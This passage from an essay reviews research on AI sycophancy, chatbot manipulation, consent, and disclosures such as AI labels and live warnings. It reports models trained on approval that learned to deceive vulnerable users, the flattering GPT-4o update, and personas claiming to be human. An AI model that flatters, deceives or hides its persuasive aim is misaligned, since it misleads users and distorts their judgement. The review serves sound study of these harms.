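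Sending another message shows only that a chatbot user has not left yet. Because users can close the app whenever they like, it is often reasonable to read each message as renewed consent. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two turns without losing their fee, and on average they went on for seven. But in the goodbye experiment, most of those who kept typing were still trying to leave. A company that treats every message as consent will also count the messages that its own tactics prompted.

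Some companion apps encourage comparison with therapy. Joshi and colleagues found that Replika lets new users choose mental wellbeing as their reason for joining and promises them a companion that "truly cares". Its terms do not specify which model will answer them.

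## Can people meaningfully consent to being flattered?

Suppose a company told users plainly that its companion chatbot would take their side and praise their ideas more than the facts support, and promised never to change this. The users' agreement would then meet the fourth condition for protective consent, but perhaps not the fifth, which requires that the practice not alter the person's judgement. Sycophancy is a hard case for that condition because people enjoy it and because it can change what they believe about themselves and their adviser.

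### How approval turns into flattery

Developers usually base part of a chatbot's post-training on human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a preference model, learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will like, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

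*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for this tendency in Anthropic's data on which of two replies people preferred. The researchers described each pair by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful replies, all else being equal.

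Agreeing with someone who is right is no fault, and the 2023 analysis did not separate that from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did. They had a model grade how far each reply agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, in three sets of human comparisons. For each set they calculated:

gap = share of pairs where the preferred reply agreed more − share where it agreed less

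In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Whether training on human feedback leads to flattery seems to depend a good deal on whom the developer asks and how they are asked.

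Developers also use models to grade replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model under grading rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they picked as likely to reward flattery. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about three points higher than when the rules played those values down. Stored information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points. A memory feature that is on by default may therefore make a chatbot more flattering, and no data setting warns users about this.

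These averages can hide what happens to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained directly on approval from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative replies, reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The experiment doesn't measure how often such training has this effect with real people, but it weakens the case for treating satisfaction ratings as a sign of consent. A company with such a model could truthfully report that nearly all its users had an honest chatbot and liked it. The other 2% would give good ratings too, because the manipulation works by winning their approval.

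### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes how training on approval went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. OpenAI says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

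Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

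By Sunday 27 April, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

A trial with real users has one advantage over a consent screen, because people experience the behaviour instead of reading about it. In this case, the trial results still favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew days later. But user feedback contributed to the withdrawal, so people's approval wasn't fixed. OpenAI's accounts don't establish what changed. Longer use may have made the praise tiresome, or public criticism may have given people a name for something they had half noticed. Most users never had a chance to agree or refuse, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not proactively announce it.

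### Flattering advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people's judgement in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either defended the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum.

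In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table compares participants the chatbot flattered with those it criticised.

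| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants who imagined a dilemma also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

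Flattered participants nonetheless rated the replies 9 to 15% better. In the live chat, they also trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Many described it as fair or objective. Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint of the paper that such descriptions were about as common among flattered participants as among those whose chatbot had criticised them.

The experiments' main weakness is that they compared flattery only with a chatbot that told people they had behaved badly, so they can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who felt less like apologising may not have owed an apology. The ratings also measured only intentions, and only after a single conversation.

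### Smaller effects and a contrary result

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built the neutral chatbot that the earlier experiments lacked, using a second model to remove validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, talking to the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral one did. Their measures differed slightly from those of Cheng and colleagues, but the result suggests that criticism accounted for part of the difference in the earlier experiments.

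Ibrahim and colleagues did find a slower effect. They assigned 1,364 people to one of three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, the flattering chatbot's users rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot's users, though they spent no less time with others. The difference was small and on a secondary measure, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support was likely to do harm.

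A much larger challenge comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, to one with instructions to be more sycophantic, or to none, and made their decision. The outcome was:

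polarisation = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary chatbot reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, and people did better on tasks that had a correct answer. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so polarisation should have risen if flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour. A more sycophantic version weakened the benefit but still didn't make people more polarised than having no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would increase polarisation.

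The results are probably compatible. A chatbot that leans towards the user's view of an investment still mentions some points against it, and the user may not have thought of them. When the user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account and few facts to add, so more of its advice is a verdict on who is right. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. So flattery seems to do the most harm when the reply contains little else.

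### Does flattery produce the wish for more of it?

The case against relying on consent here can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Consent screens out a harm only if people who knew about the harm would refuse it.
2. Many people prefer a flattering chatbot.
3. The flattery itself helps to produce that preference.

If these are true, a user's agreement is poor evidence that the flattery does them no harm.

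The premise about screening is correct but incomplete, because consent also gives permission. An adult who takes up boxing accepts the risk of a broken nose, so a broken nose doesn't mean that consent failed. If people simply liked flattery and understood its harms, the same reasoning would apply to harm from a flattering chatbot. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether flattery distorts people's preference for it.

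There is good evidence that many people prefer flattering chatbots, within limits. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over personal decisions, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

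But people don't seem to want more and more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had about 400 people discuss policy or get feedback on their emails from one of four versions of the same model. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, a version told to be objective was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable. People may prefer an agreeable chatbot to a blunt one and still be content with the amount of flattery they already get.

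It is harder to establish whether flattery produces the preference. Some of it must exist beforehand, since people liked praise before chatbots existed, and participants in the choice experiment had exchanged only a few messages with each chatbot. However, when Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want when seeking advice, they considered emotional support and validation much less important from an AI than from someone close to them. Yet people who had talked to a flattering chatbot valued it for making them feel understood. In the three-week study, this feeling grew faster with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one, and participants became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the flattering one as to friends and family. This looks like a change in what people want from a chatbot, but the studies used different participants and did not track anyone's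 taste for flattery over months.

Flattery can sustain a preference by hiding the evidence that might change it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models sycophancy as a problem of sampling, or which evidence a person sees. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that leaving a job would be wise. There are three good reasons to leave, each of which should double the odds, and three good reasons to stay, each of which should halve them. Someone who hears all six remains at 50%. If the chatbot mentions only the reasons to leave, the odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89%. Every reason is true, and the user's only mistake is to assume that the selection was fair. The user will probably think the chatbot gave good advice.

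That would explain why people called a flattering chatbot objective. It also fits a contrast that Sharma and colleagues found among Claude users. Some had sent relationship messages that Claude wrote for them and quickly regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had acted on conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had validated, and most of them continued to believe. An angry reply from a partner makes the harm obvious, but people can't recognise the harm of a false belief while they still hold it. The researchers could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so they may have missed people who changed their minds later.

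### The right to choose agreeable company

Defenders of consent can reply that adults are entitled to company that agrees with them. People choose friends who take their side and pay coaches to encourage them. Experience shapes most tastes. Someone who comes to love opera after ten years of listening has a preference that opera helped produce, but nobody thinks it counts for less. If the law ignored every preference formed this way, it could override almost any choice. Comfort also has value, and a grieving person awake at three in the morning may have no use for a balanced assessment.

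Many ChatGPT users made a similar argument when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest that followed. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user called choosing whom to talk to "a basic right", and another compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers far more posts, also found that users claimed rights to choice and access.

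OpenAI restored the model within days as an option for paying users, who, it said, preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it daily. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was perhaps 100,000 people. The posts that Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, but a right to choose doesn't depend on how many people want to use it. Many users missed a familiar working partner or objected to losing the choice, and OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update more than three months before the protest, so it would be unfair to read the protest as a demand for flattery.

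The objection is strong against any rule that would make all chatbots cold, but weaker against limits on sycophancy, because a warm reply can still point out an arithmetic error in a business plan. A user who chooses a friendly manner and then asks whether the forecast is realistic still wants an honest answer. Users can knowingly give up honest answers, for instance by asking a chatbot to play an adoring fan, and they then understand what its praise is worth. Opera lovers likewise know they are listening to opera, whereas many of the flattered participants thought they were getting objective advice.

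Paternalism also means restricting people for their own good, but flattering someone about a quarrel can harm the other person in it. If a chatbot persuades a user that they owe their sister no apology, the sister is harmed too, and she never consented to the flattery. How much weight this deserves depends on whether a flattering chatbot still makes people less willing to repair a conflict when compared with a neutral one, which remains uncertain.

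### Asking again once people have seen the cost

Researchers could resolve much of this disagreement by finding out what people prefer after seeing how flattery harmed them. Participants could use a flattering chatbot and a candid one for several months on matters whose results they can check later, such as a budget, a job application, or a quarrel in which the researchers also interview the other person. They would then compare what each chatbot told them with what happened, and choose which one to keep.

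If most people kept the flattering chatbot, overriding their choice would be hard to justify. If most switched, their earlier approval would have depended on not seeing the downside, and developers would have a strong reason not to train on that approval. The researchers could also ask people, while they are calm, which chatbot they would want the next time they are angry with someone.

So far there are only hints about whether informed people would choose to be flattered. Cheng and colleagues suggested in their preprint that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, much as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that telling people a chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong only slightly reduced their wish to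 return to it. But a general warning is much less vivid than a record of one's own mistakes. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts, found that some people who noticed the flattery began using the chatbot only for practical tasks, while one user openly preferred "significant affirmation". Informed people would probably disagree about whether they wanted flattery, and some would knowingly choose it.

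The experiment would be least informative about people like the Claude users who went on believing a conspiracy theory. They would have to accept that the theory was false before they could see believing it as a harm, and the conversations had already helped convince them it was true.

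## Do AI labels, warnings and reminders weaken a chatbot's influence?

A notice at sign-up appears long before the replies it is supposed to protect people from. A disclosure during the conversation can be short, hard to miss and specific to what the chatbot is doing at that moment. Researchers have tested several kinds of these disclosures, and the results seem to depend mostly on whether the disclosure gives people new information.

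### Labelling a message as AI-written

The simplest disclosure identifies a message's source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of label in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o that argued for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no label.

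The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so a large protective effect is unlikely. Inattention can't explain this, because 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed that an AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label.

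The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. But the researchers chose little-debated policies on which people were unlikely to have firm views, so a label had a good chance of having an effect.

Other studies do find that people rate messages lower when they are labeled as AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be significantly less persuasive than identical ones with a human label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated advice as less empathetic and less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. But these studies asked people what they thought of a message, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether it changed their minds, and people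 who think less of an adviser can still come to agree with the advice.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

In July 2026, a week before the EU's duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested that kind of disclosure in full conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade, the instructions that had worked best in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

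One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a permanent banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same label and was also told the chatbot's purpose. Their card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the instruction to conceal its aim, and their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

| Disclosure | Average change in support for the policy, in points |
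|---|---|
| None | +12.6 |
| AI label | +13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | +6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because it told participants nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 or 99% knew that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label later remembered seeing one. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose did tell participants something new, and those who learned it argued more with the chatbot in their heads and found it colder and more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they did not simply leave early.

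Halving a chatbot's influence is a large effect for a card that people had to look at for only ten seconds, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies in the experiment. But it is unclear how much of the reduction was an improvement, because the experiment measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether people got better at judging which claims to believe. The chatbot relied on evidence, some of it presumably sound, and people who know that someone wants to persuade them may discount good arguments along with bad ones.

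Disclosure also requires a purpose that someone can state. In this study, the researchers had written the chatbot's instructions and could quote them in full. A company would have to publish its own instructions honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Sycophancy is even harder to disclose because it can arise without any instruction to flatter, in which case the card would have no instruction to quote.

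### "Sponsored" labels in a shopping conversation

Disclosing a commercial purpose has worked less well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, most of them with a chatbot's help. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it was instructed to promote them.

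Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant difference from 61.2%. The labels helped people recognise the promotion only a little, raising the average score for identifying promoted books from 17.9% to 35.1%, even though they were on screen throughout.

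One possible reason is that a label on the promoted book doesn't alert people to how the chatbot describes its competitors. Purchases of sponsored books were most closely linked to what the chatbot wrote about the other books, which it described flatly or with caveats. The researchers had also asked people not to look the books up online, so even a suspicious participant had little other information.

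That makes this a hard test for labels. Real shoppers can read reviews, and they may be more careful with their own money than with a free book. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment. Still, the contrast with the policy experiment makes sense, because "this chatbot has been told to change your opinion and hide it" gives people a specific reason to argue back, while "some products will be promoted" describes an ordinary shop.

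### What happens when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest

An older experiment suggests that disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

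Advisers with the conflict of interest inflated their suggestions, and inflated them further when they knew the other person had been told about it. The people making the estimates allowed for the conflict, but not enough to cancel the extra inflation, so disclosure left them worse off on average. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and may also exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice.

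So far, there is little sign that a chatbot exaggerates more when its user has been warned. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot wasn't told which disclosure a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt. In the book experiment, the models used almost the same tactics with and without labels, although they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But if a label reduces sales, the company that runs the chatbot can strengthen its instructions, or train the model on labelled conversations until it finds arguments that work despite the label.

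The other half of the result, that people don't discount biased advice enough, does seem to carry over. Because the sponsored books were a random selection, the chatbot's enthusiasm for them was no guide to their quality. Someone who discounted it completely should have chosen a sponsored book about as often as people did when the descriptions were neutral. The labels removed only a small part of the difference:

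share of the steering removed = (61.2 − 55.5) ÷ (61.2 − 26.8) ≈ 17%

Allowing for sampling error, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, still only about a third of the steering effect.

### Recognising a tactic and resisting it

Disclosure usually relies on the idea that people who recognise manipulation can resist it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, nearly all in their twenties. For each of 11 scenarios, participants compared a manipulative answer with a neutral one and said whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one noticed unrequested product recommendations and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery. People probably notice less in everyday use, when nobody asks them about manipulation or shows them a neutral answer.

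Participants often overlooked politeness and praise because people expect them from a chatbot. In one scenario, the chatbot congratulated a user who had stopped taking their medication, and one participant called the reply "heart-warming".

Most participants resisted the tactics they saw as deceptive, but some accepted or even preferred tactics they recognised, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. A defender of consent could fairly call this an informed choice, but the participants were reading a stranger's conversation and would find it harder to judge the same comfort calmly in their own.

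*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence that people can recognize manipulation and still be influenced by it. In an earlier shopping experiment, people who correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the option it promoted. Users of ordinary websites have also reported being influenced by designs they knew to be manipulative. Such choices may be reasonable, since someone who notices that a chatbot is pushing one hotel still needs somewhere to stay and may not know whether another hotel is better.

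### Training people in advance

Another approach is to teach people about manipulative tactics before they meet them, often with weakened examples. Psychologists call this "prebunking" or, by analogy with vaccines, inoculation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 misinformation experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable content from misleading content without making them distrust everything. That is better than a general rise in suspicion, but neither of the disclosure experiments tested whether people became better at telling the two apart.

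In five studies with 7,286 people, however, training against emotional manipulation helped participants identify the tactic but didn't help them tell true content from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this research uses fixed material such as social media posts, which people can judge one at a time. But a chatbot mixes manipulative replies with useful ones, and its users want to get something done.

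### Live warnings from a separate program

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance training with warnings during a conversation. They built a program that checks each of a chatbot's replies for five tactics, including flattery, favouring a brand and claiming human experiences. When the program detects a tactic, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the user a question about it.

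The researchers assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. The chatbot used a manipulative tactic at ten set points, and after each one participants chose whether to follow its suggestion.

| Help that participants received | Manipulative suggestions they followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
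| The briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Live warnings that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warnings that they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings made a statistically significant difference, a reduction of 18 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted a hotel with a higher price and lower ratings than the alternative, half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. The briefings narrowly missed significance, but they may well work too, since a trial with 30 people per group can miss a real effect. The groups were also too small to establish that dismissable warnings are better than the other kinds of help. But there was no sign that forcing people to write an answer worked better than a warning they could dismiss.

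Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, and the researchers had named flagging in advance as their main outcome. None of the four kinds of help significantly increased it, and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that people can resist a tactic without explicitly recognising it. Alternatively, participants in the groups with live warnings may have seen no point in reporting messages they had just been warned about.

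False alarms make the favourable result harder to interpret. People with dismissable warnings received about 13 alerts over 28 replies, about four of them after replies that the researchers had scripted as neutral. Alerts on nearly half the replies might make people wary of all suggestions, including good ones. The result is also limited because participants didn't have to pay for the hotel or stay in it.

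It also isn't clear how long any of these benefits last. Researchers tested the disclosure of purpose, the "Sponsored" labels and the live warnings in a single session each, and measured their effects during it or immediately afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their own intervention may weaken as people get used to it, which would fit the habituation to security warnings that Vance and colleagues observed. A live tool that stays silent most of the time might lose its effect more slowly than a permanent banner, but only if its makers can reduce the false alarms.

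A warning program of this kind has an advantage over a company's own disclosures because someone other than the chatbot's provider can run it. But it has to read every message, and someone could misuse it to steer people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want such programs to run on the user's own device and be independently audited, though their prototype sent conversations to a server.

### Reminders for lonely users

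Users of companion chatbots may value the conversation even though they know they are not talking to a human. Some new laws require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticise this approach in an opinion paper of February 2026, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

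Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew that their companions weren't human and became strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is software and won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment. It could also be painful for someone who already feels isolated to hear that their one source of support isn't a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

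The claim that reminders add little is well supported, since almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to an AI without being told. It is also reasonable to suspect that reminders do harm, but the evidence is less direct and includes some support from experiments on empathy. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a similar effect in a separate experiment. A reminder may well take away some of the comfort of a reply, but not necessarily all of it, because people in the first empathy study felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were correctly labelled.

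Laestadius and Campos-Castillo still think that careful timing could make reminders useful in some situations, and that reminders are probably less risky in less emotional conversations. A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning lonely users to receive reminders or not and following them for several months, with safeguards for anyone in distress. It could also test a message telling users how long the conversation has lasted, which they may not know.

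### Characters that claim to be human

A label can also lose its meaning when the chatbot contradicts it. A screenshot in *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) shows that Character.AI's chat window carried the words "This is A.I." in small type in January 2026. In November 2026, Phillips asked chatbots on several services whether they were human (*The Ticker Tape*). One character on Character.AI answered that she was. Another, playing Oscar Wilde, replied "I am quite human, I assure you". A chatbot on the companion app Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", and one on Kindroid claimed to have been born human. Pi, a general assistant, answered that it was an AI.

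These are only a few exchanges, and some of the answers are harmless. Nobody who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde expects to reach him, and constantly breaking character would spoil the story. But someone who asks the question seriously is the person who most needs a true answer.

Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how often chatbots disclose that they are AI when asked. They put 20 versions of the question to six text models under different instructions. As ordinary assistants, most of the models disclosed it almost every time. When given a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most did so less than half the time, although the instructions didn't tell them to lie. When the instructions forbade disclosure, each of the six disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

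The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test covered only a single question and answer, but Phillips's transcripts suggest that the problem persists. Gausen and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to always disclose being an AI when asked. When the rest of the instructions still forbade this, the models answered honestly less than 25% of the time.

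## Can limits be built into the model's behaviour?

Gausen and colleagues found that an instruction to disclose being an AI mostly failed when an operator's other instructions forbade disclosure. A developer can try to make a rule less dependent on the operator's instructions by training it into the model. If the rule then holds regardless of what the user has agreed to, it is a behavioural limit, and it protects users equally whether or not they open the terms of service.

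### From a written rule to a released model

Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot must not use guilt to keep people from leaving.

1. The developer writes the rule down, with examples that separate a guilt trip from a friendly farewell. OpenAI keeps its rules in a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic keeps its own in a "constitution".
2. It trains the model towards the rule. People or other models write conversations in which a user says goodbye, grade several possible replies, and adjust the model so that the better ones become more likely.
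3. It tests the model before release, using goodbyes that were not in the training material. A second model usually does the grading, because there are too many replies for people to read.
4. It monitors the model in use, looking for pleas that the tests missed, and feeds them back into the training.

Any of these steps can fail while the others seem to work. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, but its training had begun to reward users' approval more heavily and it had no launch test for flattery. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, treats the episode as a reason for outsiders to test models too. OpenAI has since built more tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set that measures how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

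Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading what a model writes may now catch fewer problems, because more of its reasoning happens internally. Anthropic therefore runs some monitors that inspect internal activity, though Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. Flattery is easier to catch than most misbehaviour because it has to appear in the reply. But if a model praises a flawed business plan, an internal monitor might show whether the model had registered the flaw first, which the reply alone can't show.

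### What the developers' rules forbid

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency is the most relevant to manipulation. It means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

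The Spec has to guard against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", a phrase quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also has to guard against a model that privately decides what someone really wants and acts on its guess. To avoid both, OpenAI says the model should raise what the user may have overlooked, for instance that they might regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to them.

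An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), stated the rule on flattery more bluntly: the model is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It could sympathise with someone's reasons for a view but should not change its answer just to agree. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the October 2026 Spec with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

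Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character. Claude should be "diplomatically honest" and not "dishonestly diplomatic". It should avoid sycophancy and not encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is good for them. It may change people's minds with evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. In doubtful cases, the test is whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. If not, something has probably gone wrong. That test should catch a hidden instruction to promote a product. It could miss an open guilt trip, where nothing is hidden, but the rule about psychological weaknesses covers that case.

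Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements restrain a model that defies the people in charge of it. A clingy AI companion may be doing what its operator wants, so it could meet all of these requirements. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* also mentions policies for "sensitive human-AI interactions".

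### Which rules users and operators can switch off

Much of what these documents contain is a set of defaults. OpenAI sorts its rules by who can override them.

| Level in the Model Spec | What it takes to override the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody can do so in a conversation; OpenAI has to rewrite the Spec |
| User-level | An explicit request |
| Guideline | A hint from the context is enough |

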